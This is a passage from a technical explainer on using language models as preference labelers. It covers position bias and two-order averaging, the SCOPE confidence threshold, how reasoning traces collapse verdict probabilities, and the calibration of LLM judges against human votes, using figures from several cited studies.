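Lee and colleagues measured position bias by asking about each pair twice, the second time with the two responses swapped. A labeler that judges only content picks the same response both times, which means it picks a different position each time. They counted how often it picked the same position instead, using summaries and a prompt that asked for written reasoning:

| Labeler | Same position both times | Position it favored in those cases |
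|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | first, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | second, 99% of the time |

The 56% consists almost entirely of pairs where the extra-small model picked the second position both times (about 55% of all pairs). It picked the first position both times on fewer than 1%. A labeler that flipped a coin for every verdict would have a similar total, picking the same position twice on half of all pairs, but it would favor the two positions equally often.

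The measure also depends on the pairs. A labeler with a slight bias toward the first position gives inconsistent answers only when the two responses are close, as in the wifi pair, where neither reply is harmful. It therefore looks more biased on a dataset full of close pairs. The 18% for the large model applies only to these summaries, and harmlessness data could well give a higher or lower figure.

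Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are more capable and so judge more by content. Results from their three models support that, but it is harder to explain why the large model favored the first response while the other two favored the second. Because the direction varies, a developer can't correct for position bias with a fixed adjustment taken from another labeler, even one from the same model family.

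Position bias makes the label for a pair depend on which response came first. Its effect on the preference model depends on how the developer ordered the responses. If the order is random, the bias acts mostly as noise, because it helps each kind of response as often as it hurts it. If the software always puts, say, the newer model's response first, the preference model learns to favor whatever is typical of the newer model.

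Bai and colleagues don't mention option order or position bias where they describe their labeling method and its results, and they don't describe asking in both orders. Any position bias probably had a limited effect overall, since the same model wrote both responses in each pair and there is no obvious reason for the better one to have come first more often, but individual targets could still have been far off. If the answers in their few-shot examples favored one letter, the effect would have been similar.

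### Asking in both orders and averaging

The standard correction, which Lee and colleagues applied to all their labels, is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. In the wifi example, the first prompt shows the refusal with reasons as (A), and the target for it is 0.75. The second prompt shows it as (B). This time the model gives 0.40 to each letter and 0.20 to other tokens, so the probability for the refusal with reasons is 0.50. The average is

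(0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625.

The software has to average the probabilities for the same reply, whose letter changes when the order is swapped. In the swapped prompt, the probability for the refusal with reasons is the one on "B". Code that averages the probability of "A" in both prompts measures the labeler's lean toward the first position. A labeler with a consistent preference of 0.90 for one reply would then get (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50. Because each reply gets each letter once, the correct average also cancels any preference for the letter itself.

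A developer could average the log-odds instead. The log-odds of 0.75 are 1.10 and those of 0.50 are 0, so the mean is 0.55, which corresponds to a probability of 0.634. This is the right method if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever reply comes first. In the example, a true preference of 0.55 in log-odds plus a position effect of 0.55 gives 1.10 in one order, and 0.55 minus 0.55 gives 0 in the other, so the average recovers the preference exactly.

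Averaging the probabilities from the two orders and averaging their log-odds give similar results when the probabilities are moderate, but not when they are extreme. If one order gives 0.999 and the other 0.10, the average probability is 0.55, while the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.91 because the very confident answer outweighs a fairly clear answer the other way. Lee et al. and Badshah et al. both average the probabilities, which is more cautious when a labeler tends to be overconfident.

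Averaging also softens the labels, and it softens them most where the order made the most difference:

| Probability for a reply when shown first | When shown second | Average | Score gap for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

With only the first prompt, the wifi pair would have a target of 0.75 and a score gap of 1.10. Averaging cuts that gap by more than half. In the last row, the labeler was confident both times but only the position mattered, so the pair ends up with no preference. The preference model learns to score the two replies equally, which is reasonable when the labeler has given no usable information about them. The average is the same as if the labeler had answered 0.50 in both orders, so a developer who wants to monitor position bias should keep both probabilities.

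Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries. Randomizing the order and asking once gives the same target on average, just as drawing one principle at random does. The individual labels are noisier, but the same number of queries covers twice as many pairs. Asking twice makes more sense when pairs are scarce, or when someone will use individual labels, for example to filter the data.

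Neither approach removes biases that don't depend on position. If the labeler prefers a response because it is longer, it will prefer that response in both orders. Averaging also doesn't make a weak labeler accurate. Lee and colleagues report 62.7% agreement with humans for the extra-small model, and that figure already includes the correction.

### Combining before the verdict

Suppose a labeler compares two replies in both orders, and gives one reply a 0.75 probability of being better in one order and 0.40 in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.575, which still favors that reply. Turning each probability into a verdict before combining them gives a tie, because it discards the fact that the labeler was surer in one order than in the other.

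Wang and colleagues tested both with Llama-3.1-8B, using written reasoning and a choice between "better", "equal" and "worse". For each method they took either the most likely answer or the average:

| How the verdict is read | Orders combined | Accuracy, RewardBench | Squared error, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | after | 56.7% | 0.240 |
| Most likely answer | before | 73.1% | 0.265 |
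| Average | after | 73.2% | 0.207 |
| Average | before | 73.2% | 0.222 |

The 16-point gain in the first two rows comes entirely from pairs on which the two orders disagreed, since the timing of the combination doesn't affect accuracy when they agree. The gain also shows how badly position bias affected this model. When the orders disagree, however, combining first and then naming a winner replaces a tie with a firm verdict that is often wrong, which raises the squared error.

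With averages, combining the two orders first did not change accuracy but made the squared error slightly worse. For training targets, the developer should keep the probabilities from both orders and not round them at the end. When to combine them matters mainly to people who need a single winner.

A stronger judge has less to gain from using probabilities. When GPT-4o chose directly between two replies without written reasoning, its accuracy on RewardBench was 89.7% with two verdicts and 90.5% with two averaged probabilities.

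### SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues (February 2026) use the two-order average to decide which verdicts to accept. They had four open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, judge 2,000 pairs, excluding ties, from each of three human-labeled benchmarks. They compared three confidence measures: the probability from a single order, agreement between the two orders' verdicts, and the averaged probability.

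Asking in both orders raised accuracy by 0.1 to 5 percentage points over asking in one. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained the most, rising from 75.7% to 80.7% on RewardBench. The two-order methods used the same verdicts, so comparing them tests only the confidence attached to each verdict. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gave a lower calibration error than using agreement between the verdicts in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, the error was 0.104 for averaging, 0.152 for agreement and 0.210 for a single order. We would expect this if the size of the preference in each order carries information, because agreement records only whether the two verdicts match.

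SCOPE turns the averaged probability p into an uncertainty score, the entropy:

uncertainty = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. For the wifi pair, it is 0.56 with the single-order probability of 0.75 and 0.66 with the average of 0.625. When the two orders disagree, averaging them makes the verdict more uncertain, even if the labeler was confident each time.

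SCOPE accepts verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold and discards the others. To set the threshold, the developer needs a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and some pairs with human labels. At 10%, each correct accepted verdict on these pairs subtracts 0.1 from a running total, and each wrong one adds 0.9. SCOPE picks the highest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With 100 accepted verdicts, 9 errors give 8.1 − 9.1 = −1.0, which passes, and 10 errors give 0, which fails. The limit is −1 instead of 0 because the next, unseen verdict could be wrong. If new pairs come from the same source as the labeled ones, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts stays at or below 10%.

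In the experiments, error rates ranged from 9.7% to 9.9%, but the share of verdicts SCOPE accepted varied much more. On MT-Bench, it accepted 24.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 54.3% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, it accepted 98.3% of Qwen2.5-32B's. About 200 human-labeled pairs were enough to get most of the benefit.

The guarantee failed when the source of the pairs changed. With a threshold set on RewardBench, error rates on the harder Chatbot Arena pairs ran from 15% to 20%. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels used to set the threshold, the error rate stayed low, but SCOPE accepted almost nothing. Human raters often disagree about preferences, so real labels could easily be noisy enough to cause the same problem.

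Discarding uncertain verdicts harms preference data in a way the error rate doesn't measure. The accepted pairs are mostly the clear ones, so a preference model trained only on them gets few, if any, examples of replies that should score about the same. The wifi pair, at 0.625, would probably be discarded. A soft target keeps such a pair in the data and gives it a small score gap, with no threshold to set. SCOPE looks more useful for finding pairs worth sending to human raters.

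## Reasoning before the verdict

A feedback model that must answer with a letter immediately has to compare the responses in a single prediction. Many developers have it write out a comparison first. This often makes weaker labelers more accurate, but it also pushes the probability of each letter toward 0 or 1, so the resulting target is close to a hard label.

### Two procedures

Bai and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice prompt as a chat. The user's message contains the conversation, the principle and the two options. The assistant's message begins with "Let's think step-by-step", and the feedback model, here an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, continues with its reasoning. They did this partly to improve accuracy and partly because people can read a chain of thought, which makes it easier to see why the labeler preferred a reply.

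Six worked examples come before the question, each with reasoning that the researchers wrote by hand and a named winner. In one, a user asks for an outline of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire with numbered sections. The researchers wrote that the two outlines were roughly comparable, then chose (B) for following the formatting instructions. That verdict is reasonable, but a labeler that imitates the example will make a firm choice even when the replies are nearly equal. (B) wins in four of the six examples, which might tilt the labeler toward that letter, though the paper has no test of this. The software inserted a random principle into each example and left the reasoning unchanged, so an argument about honesty could appear under a principle about family-friendliness.

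Lee and colleagues called the model twice. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better, followed by "Rationale:", and the model writes its explanation. The second prompt adds that explanation and the usual ending, "Preferred Summary=", to the original prompt, and the software reads the model's probabilities for "1" and "2".

The explanations came from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so gives the same text every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so two sampled traces for the same pair can reach opposite verdicts.

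The explanations were short, averaging 61 tokens for summaries, and some of them hardly count as reasoning before the verdict. One that the paper prints, for a post about a long-distance girlfriend who hasn't started college, opens with "Summary 2 is better", so the verdict can't draw on the reasons that follow. One of those reasons, that the other summary has the girlfriend graduating from college, is also wrong.

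### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Bai and colleagues found that reasoning significantly improved larger models' accuracy on the 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers wrote. They plot the results but don't state the size of the gain. Reasoning also helped on the 254 conversations in which models had to tell harmful assistant behavior from ethical behavior.

Lee and colleagues give exact figures. Each cell below shows agreement with human preferences without reasoning and then with it:

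| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base preamble, no exemplars | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed preamble, no exemplars | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed preamble, 1 exemplar | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed preamble, 2 exemplars | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

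Reasoning helped on summaries in every row, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so no single gain is convincing, but four gains in the same direction probably reflect a real effect. On the two dialogue tasks, reasoning helped only with the base preamble. The detailed preamble may already supply some of what reasoning adds, since it tells the model what to look for.

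On harmlessness, reasoning with two exemplars lowered the score by 2.4 points, the largest change in the table. The best harmlessness prompt, at 72.1%, used the base preamble, two exemplars and no reasoning. The prompt asks which response is more harmful, and writing out an argument may make the model more likely to lose track of the reversal, but nobody has tested this.

Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on both the judge and the form of the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge gained or lost on RewardBench and MT-Bench when it wrote a brief explanation first. All figures use the full probabilities, not just the most likely answer.

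| Judge | Separate scores, RewardBench | Separate scores, MT-Bench | Direct choice, RewardBench | Direct choice, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 | −2.8 | +5.6 | +3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −8.3 | −11.4 | +4.8 | +8.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | −10.6 | −9.5 | +20.9 | +42.0 |

The small judges needed reasoning to choose directly between two replies. Without it, Prometheus was right on only 33.4% of the MT-Bench pairs, which is worse than guessing, so its 42-point gain from reasoning is mostly a recovery from a format it couldn't handle. When the judges gave scores, reasoning usually hurt. Across separate and side-by-side scoring combined, the version without reasoning won 30 of 40 comparisons.

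Much of that damage comes from losing the spread of probabilities over the ratings. When Wang and colleagues scored responses separately on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points if they used the mean rating, but only 1.4 points if they used the most likely one. Reasoning had concentrated the probability on a single rating, so the mean carried little more information than the most likely rating.

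Judges can also be measured by how consistent their verdicts are with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give a decision without an explanation. Consistency fell for most judges, on easy and hard pairs alike. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. This split between weak and strong judges resembles the one in Wang and colleagues' direct-choice results, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

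### Why the probability collapses

Suppose the feedback model reasons about the wifi pair three times. Two of the traces favor (A) because it explains the refusal, and they end with a probability of 0.99 for (A). The third favors (B) because (A) lectures the user while (B) declines politely enough, and it ends with 0.01 for (A). The average is 1.99 / 3 = 0.663, a mild preference for (A), even though each trace ends with a probability close to 0 or 1.

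The general rule is a sum over every trace z that the model could write:

P(A) = Σ P(z) × P(A | z).

P(z) is the probability that the model writes that trace, and P(A | z) is the probability of (A) once the trace is in the prompt. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives this formula for any model that reasons before it answers, and uses a separate symbol for the probability that the same model gives when asked directly. The two can differ, so although the feedback model gave (A) a probability of 0.75 when asked directly, its average over traces could be higher or lower.

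Running the labeler once gives P(A | z) for a single reasoning trace z. If the trace ends with "so (A) is better", the labeler will almost certainly output A, whatever the replies are like, because B would contradict the text just before it. P(A | z) then mostly measures how clear the trace's conclusion was.

The language model may begin committing to an answer much earlier than the last sentence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealized model with three stages. The language model first samples a hypothesis about the answer. It then writes reasoning conditioned on that hypothesis, with tokens that fit the hypothesis more likely than tokens that contradict it. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence based on everything it has written. In this account, the reasoning is closer to a defense of the first guess than to a search for the answer. Lee and colleagues' explanation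 that opened with its verdict is an extreme case.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) suggests that deleting the sentence that names the winner does not restore the uncertainty. In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, reasoned and answered several times in a row with all the earlier text still in view. The first answer carried some uncertainty, but after a single round the log-probabilities of later answers were close to 0, which means near certainty. The paper adds that the reasoning need not contain the answer word for word, as long as it clearly points to it. On one set of image questions, traces that mentioned the eventual answer more often gave it a higher probability, even when it was incorrect.

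For the wifi pair it is possible to say how much information one trace hides. The variance of a choice between two options is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (average variance within a trace) + (variance between traces).

With p = 0.663, the total variance is 0.223. The variance within each trace is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.010, and the other 0.213 is variance between traces. About 96% of the uncertainty therefore comes from which trace the model wrote, and the probability measured after a single trace does not reflect this uncertainty.

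If the developer draws that trace by ordinary sampling, it is a random draw from the sum above, so the probability that follows it is right on average. For the wifi pair, it would be 0.99 about two times in three and 0.01 otherwise. Over many similar pairs, the preference model can still learn something close to 0.663 from such labels. A greedy trace is always the same text, so if it favors (A), the label is 0.99 however many times the developer runs the model. On a large group of similar pairs, greedy labels could favor explained refusals nearly every time, although a third of the model's possible reasoning leads to the opposite verdict.

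### How much spread is left

Wang and colleagues measured the collapse as the standard deviation of the judge's answer distribution, with the answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For two options this is 0.5 when the judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. The figures are averages over all pairs in a benchmark:

| Judge and format | RewardBench, no reasoning | RewardBench, reasoning | MT-Bench, no reasoning | MT-Bench, reasoning |
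|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct choice | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct choice | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.065, about what a judge would produce if it were evenly split on one pair in eight and certain about the rest. With reasoning, the average was 0.002, equivalent to an even split on one pair in 250. GPT-4o was already very sure of its judgments without reasoning, and with reasoning it had almost no uncertainty left. For comparison, the wifi pair at 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.43.

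Llama's direct choices were much less extreme. Even after reasoning, the spread of its judgments was larger than GPT-4o's without reasoning, 3.3 times as large on RewardBench and 1.6 times as large on MT-Bench. Perhaps a small model reaches less clear conclusions in its reasoning, or follows that reasoning less faithfully. A developer shouldn't assume that every labeler's spread collapses to the same degree.

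Asking in both orders restores a little of the lost variety, since two confident traces that disagree average to 0.50. The averaged targets then cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. In Lee and colleagues' position-bias test, PaLM 2 Large contradicted itself on 18% of pairs, so roughly that share would land near 0.5 if its probabilities were this extreme. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning makes severe position bias more common, where the judge is confident in both orders but contradicts itself.

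### Averaging over several traces

The formula suggests sampling several traces per pair and averaging the resulting probabilities. Averaging their log-odds would be wrong because the formula is a sum of probabilities. For 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, it would give 0.82 instead of 0.66.

Bai and colleagues tried this with five traces on their 438 comparisons and report "a further small boost" in accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries and lost accuracy at every setting:

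| Traces in each order | Sampling temperature | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The result at temperature 1.0 is worse than the 77.4% that the same preamble reached without reasoning. That setting is also the closest to the sum over traces, because a lower temperature makes the most likely traces even more likely. Results with 4 and 16 traces differed by at most 0.4 points. If the problem had been noise from too few traces, using more should have helped, so the sampled traces themselves must have favored the wrong summary more often.

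Lee and colleagues suspect that sampling produced lower-quality explanations, though they found no common pattern when they read them. In one example they print, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the labeler chose the first summary under greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, it chose the second, explaining that it named the parasite, but only the first summary does.

The two papers may disagree partly because they compared averaging with different baselines. Lee and colleagues used a single greedy trace. Bai and colleagues don't say how they produced their single trace, but if they sampled it, averaging had more room to help. When two thirds of the possible traces favor the better reply, one sampled trace picks it 67% of the time, while the majority of five picks it 79%. A greedy trace has no sampling randomness, so averaging has less to fix. The prompts also differed, since Bai and colleagues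 showed the model six examples of good reasoning and the prompt in Lee and colleagues' test had none.

The small boost may also have been noise. At an accuracy of 85%, a test with 438 comparisons has a standard error of 1.7 points. The 5.2-point drop that Lee and colleagues found on several thousand comparisons is much harder to explain as noise, so the evidence leans against averaging as a way to get more accurate verdicts, at least for 2023 models that write short explanations.

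But accuracy is the wrong test if the aim is a graded target. A labeler that is right on 78% of pairs and always assigns its choice a probability of 0.99 has an average squared error of 0.216. A labeler that is right on only 74% but always assigns its choice 0.74 has a lower error, 0.192. Neither paper reports the squared error of its averaged labels, and neither team trained a preference model on them. Bai and colleagues observed that soft labels with reasoning would require several traces per label, but they trained on clamped probabilities instead. Wang and colleagues say they didn't try averaging over many reasoning runs.

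Averaging only a few traces gives a coarse target. With five traces that each end at 0.99 or 0.01, only six averages are possible, and the two nearest to 0.663 are 0.598 and 0.794. The standard error of the average is 0.21 with five traces and 0.12 with 16. Splitting the traces between the two response orders corrects for position bias without requiring more traces.

The cost of averaging depends on the length of the traces. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one summary pair with GPT-4, at 2023 prices, cost about $0.06 for both orders, against $0.67 for a human label. Most of the $0.06 was for the 830-token prompt. Their 16 traces per order would have cost about $0.91 if the prompt were charged again for every trace, but about $0.17 if it were processed once per order and reused for all 16. This saving mostly disappears for judges that write thousands of tokens, because the traces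 are then the main cost.

### Judges that reason at length

The explanations in the 2022 and 2023 papers were a few sentences long. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In some of these models the reasoning can be switched off, which allows a cleaner comparison of judging with and without it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) were about 10 points more accurate with reasoning on, for less than twice the computation. Other aids for the models without reasoning, such as combining several answers, generally fell short of that.

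*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks for judges. The results suggest that both the benefit of reasoning and the extra computation it requires can vary by subject and benchmark. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported significant gains from reasoning for larger models. Small models of that time probably couldn't reason well enough to benefit as much, but the small Qwen3 models evidently can.

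Reasoning also helps models trained as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a pairwise judge built on Qwen3-8B reached 79.8% accuracy without reasoning and 85.0% with it. The reference labels came from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model's verdicts. The reasoning judge also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the 5.2-point gain. Using pairwise judges to train a policy sharply increased computation, especially with the reasoning judge.

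Longer traces probably make the collapse worse. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) examines training that rewards a model according to the probability it gives to a reference answer after reasoning. As the traces get longer, that probability becomes less useful for telling good reasoning from bad, and the rewards bunch together. A preference label read off after a long trace is the same kind of probability, though the paper doesn't study judges.

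Developers therefore tend not to take such a judge's confidence from its final letter. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, consider some methods that read a single token's probabilities inapplicable to judges that reason. One of their alternatives is to sample the whole judgment several times and count the votes. They tried 5 to 30 samples at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and 10 samples at 0.7 worked best. For a judge that reasons, counting votes is nearly the same as averaging the verdict's probability over traces, because each trace ends in a near-certain verdict. The match between vote share and actual accuracy varied widely between model families.

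The other alternative needs only one trace. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the judge's internal activations at the last token whether the verdict is correct. If the judge picks (A) for the wifi pair and the probe gives a 0.62 chance that this is right, 0.62 can serve as the target. The probe takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling 10 judgments. To train it, a developer needs thousands of pairs with known answers and access to the judge's activations. Companies that sell model access through an API generally don't provide those activations.

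## Calibration of the labels

To find out whether a target of 0.75 is too high, a developer has to compare it with something, and for preference labels there are several candidates. Suppose 100 people see the wifi pair. Sixty prefer reply (A), the refusal with reasons, and 40 prefer reply (B), "I can't answer that". The right target for (A) depends on what the label is supposed to match:

| What the label should match | Target for (A) |
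|---|---|
| The answer of one rater | 1 for 60 of the raters, 0 for the other 40 |
| The majority of the 100 | 1 |
| The share of raters who agree | 0.60 |
| A correct reading of a principle about harm alone | 0.50, since neither reply is harmful |
| A correct reading of a principle that rewards courtesy | 1, or close to it |

Whether a labeler counts as overconfident depends on whether its probabilities are compared with the majority preference or with the answers of single raters. Suppose raters split 60/40 on a large set of pairs, and a labeler always gives the more popular reply 0.99. Against the majority, it is off by only 0.01. It agrees with a single rater 60% of the time, so against those answers its confidence is 0.39 too high. A labeler that gives the more popular reply 0.60 on the same pairs is perfectly calibrated to single raters but far too cautious about the majority.

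Single raters and the share lead to the same target on average. If 60% of raters prefer (A), the expected squared error of a target p against a random rater's answer is

0.6 (1 − p)² + 0.4 p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.6. Thousands of pairs with one vote each can therefore calibrate a labeler to the share, although no single vote reveals it. Majorities depend on the size of the panel. Three raters drawn from the same population would favor (A) 65% of the time, and five would favor it 68% of the time.

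Calibration is also a property of groups of pairs. Suppose a labeler gives 0.60 to 1,000 pairs and raters agree with its choice on 600 of them. The raters might be split 60/40 on every pair, or they might be unanimous on every pair, with the labeler picking the wrong reply on 400. The calibration error is zero in both cases, but a preference model that could tell the pairs apart should treat the two cases very differently.

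Bai and colleagues wanted the labeler to interpret the principles correctly, but researchers usually test calibration against human votes or questions with known answers.

### The evidence from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in July 2022. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, in a format much like the wifi pair's prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

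The same paper also tested a policy trained with RLHF, which looked badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the answers that earned the most reward. The policy's probabilities were therefore too extreme, though they still carried information about which answers were likely to be right. Setting the temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between two options by 2.5, largely fixed the miscalibration across several sets of questions.

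*Constitutional AI* (December 2022) includes a figure showing that the feedback model's log-probabilities were "reasonably well-calibrated" on the paper's own evaluation questions. Anthropic's researchers had decided the right answers, so the figure measures agreement with their judgment, not how closely the probabilities match the share of ordinary raters who would choose each answer. The training pairs were probably also harder to judge, since one model wrote both replies in each pair.

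### Stated and measured confidence in newer judges

Later results look much worse. In March 2026, Landesberg tested two ways of getting a probability from a judge on 490 pairs. One used the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1. The other asked the judge for the probability that (A) is better, as a number between 0 and 1. The table groups the pairs by the resulting probability and shows how often (A) had the higher reference score:

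| Range | Log-probabilities: average | (A) won | Asked in words: average | (A) won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the log-probabilities gave a response about a 0.98 chance of winning, it won only 61% of the time. The average gap between the probability and the win rate was 0.27 for log-probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities stated in words. Landesberg doesn't name the judge in this test, but it may have been GPT-5, which made the paper's main pairwise comparisons.

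Those averages count every row equally, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs each row contains. It does describe the log-probabilities as mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2, so weighting the rows by their number of pairs would probably raise 0.27 to above 0.3. The middle rows may contain so few pairs that their win rates are mostly noise. If a row had 20 pairs, the standard error of its win rate would be about 11 percentage points.

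Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the prompt, which asks for a single number and no explanation. Perhaps a model trained as an assistant is more likely to express uncertainty by writing 0.7 than by spreading its probability between two letters.

Asking a judge to state its uncertainty didn't remove overconfidence either. When Landesberg had a judge give 95% confidence intervals for its quality scores, the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

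Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking the judge for it, by taking the share of 10 sampled verdicts that agreed, and by rescaling the probabilities of the two letters. For three of the weaker judges, the expected calibration error in percentage points was:

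| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Stated confidence | Share of 10 verdicts | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

Stronger judges did better. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right on 76.9% of the pairs, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 12.1 points. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is about 89% for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the two may have been about equally confident on average. The large difference in their calibration errors would then come entirely from the difference in their accuracy.

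An accuracy of 20% on a choice between two responses is odd, since random guessing gets 50%. It might be this low because a judge counts as right only if it picks the correct response in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from comparing confidence in one verdict with accuracy over two. The direction of the result is probably right, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of these errors for the weaker judges.

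### Squared error and human disagreement

Wang and colleagues also compared squared errors. Each cell shows the error with written reasoning and then without it:

| Judge and format | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct choice | 0.094 → 0.077 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 0.099 → 0.102 | 0.115 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct choice | 0.187 → 0.214 | 0.126 → 0.135 |
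| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 0.198 → 0.155 | 0.129 → 0.104 |

Removing the reasoning clearly lowered the error of GPT-4o's direct choices. On MT-Bench the error fell even though accuracy dropped from 87.3% to 85.9%, so the improvement probably came from less extreme probabilities. Llama's error on direct choices rose, probably because it picked the right reply less often without reasoning. A developer with a weak labeler may therefore have to keep the reasoning and accept more extreme probabilities to get more accurate verdicts.

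RewardBench has one preferred response per pair, so its labels are 0 or 1. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues averaged the human votes, so a pair on which people split evenly has a label of 0.5. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, letting it choose among five grades, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", instead of two options lowered the error on MT-Bench from 0.101 to 0.087 but raised it on RewardBench from 0.077 to 0.106. A "slightly better" verdict produces a moderate prediction, which suits a split vote but has a larger squared error than a confident correct prediction when the label is 1.

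Even MT-Bench gives only a rough measure of the share of people who prefer one response over the other. It has 3,355 votes on 1,814 comparisons, and 853 of those comparisons have a single vote.

Wang and colleagues also used the 961 comparisons with several votes to check whether judges are less certain where people disagree. For GPT-4o's direct choices, the rank correlation between the spread of the judge's probabilities and the spread of human votes was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. For Llama, it was about zero. Even the highest of these correlations is weak, so a labeler's probability of 0.60 is poor evidence that people would split 60/40 on that particular pair.

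### Why the results differ

The 2022 labelers that looked well calibrated were mostly pretrained models, while the newer studies used models trained further as assistants or judges. This difference may explain the newer labelers' overconfidence. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next token a probability that matches how often it occurs, while later training rewards good answers, which has no such effect on the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' result for the RLHF policy fits this explanation, but the newer studies didn't include pretrained judges, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the extra training.

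A judge's calibration error depends heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. A judge that always gives a confidence of 0.95 has a calibration error of 0.05 if it is right on 90% of the pairs and 0.45 if it is right on half. Radharapu and colleagues tested the same judges on several benchmarks. Llama 8B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.038 on RewardBench, where judges tend to be accurate, and 0.188 on JudgeBench. A developer who checks a labeler only on easy pairs may conclude that it needs no correction.

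Noisy reference labels make judges look more overconfident than they are. If a reference label is right with probability r, and a judge's choice is truly right with probability p, the two agree with probability

r p + (1 − r)(1 − p).

With p = 0.98 and r = 0.75, they agree on 74% of pairs. Noise alone is unlikely to explain Landesberg's 61%, though, because the reference labels would have to be wrong on about 39% of the pairs in that row. In the paper's larger comparison, GPT-5 agreed with the same kind of reference on 81% of the pairs where both had a preference, so the labels can't generally be wrong that often. The 490 pairs may have been harder than average.

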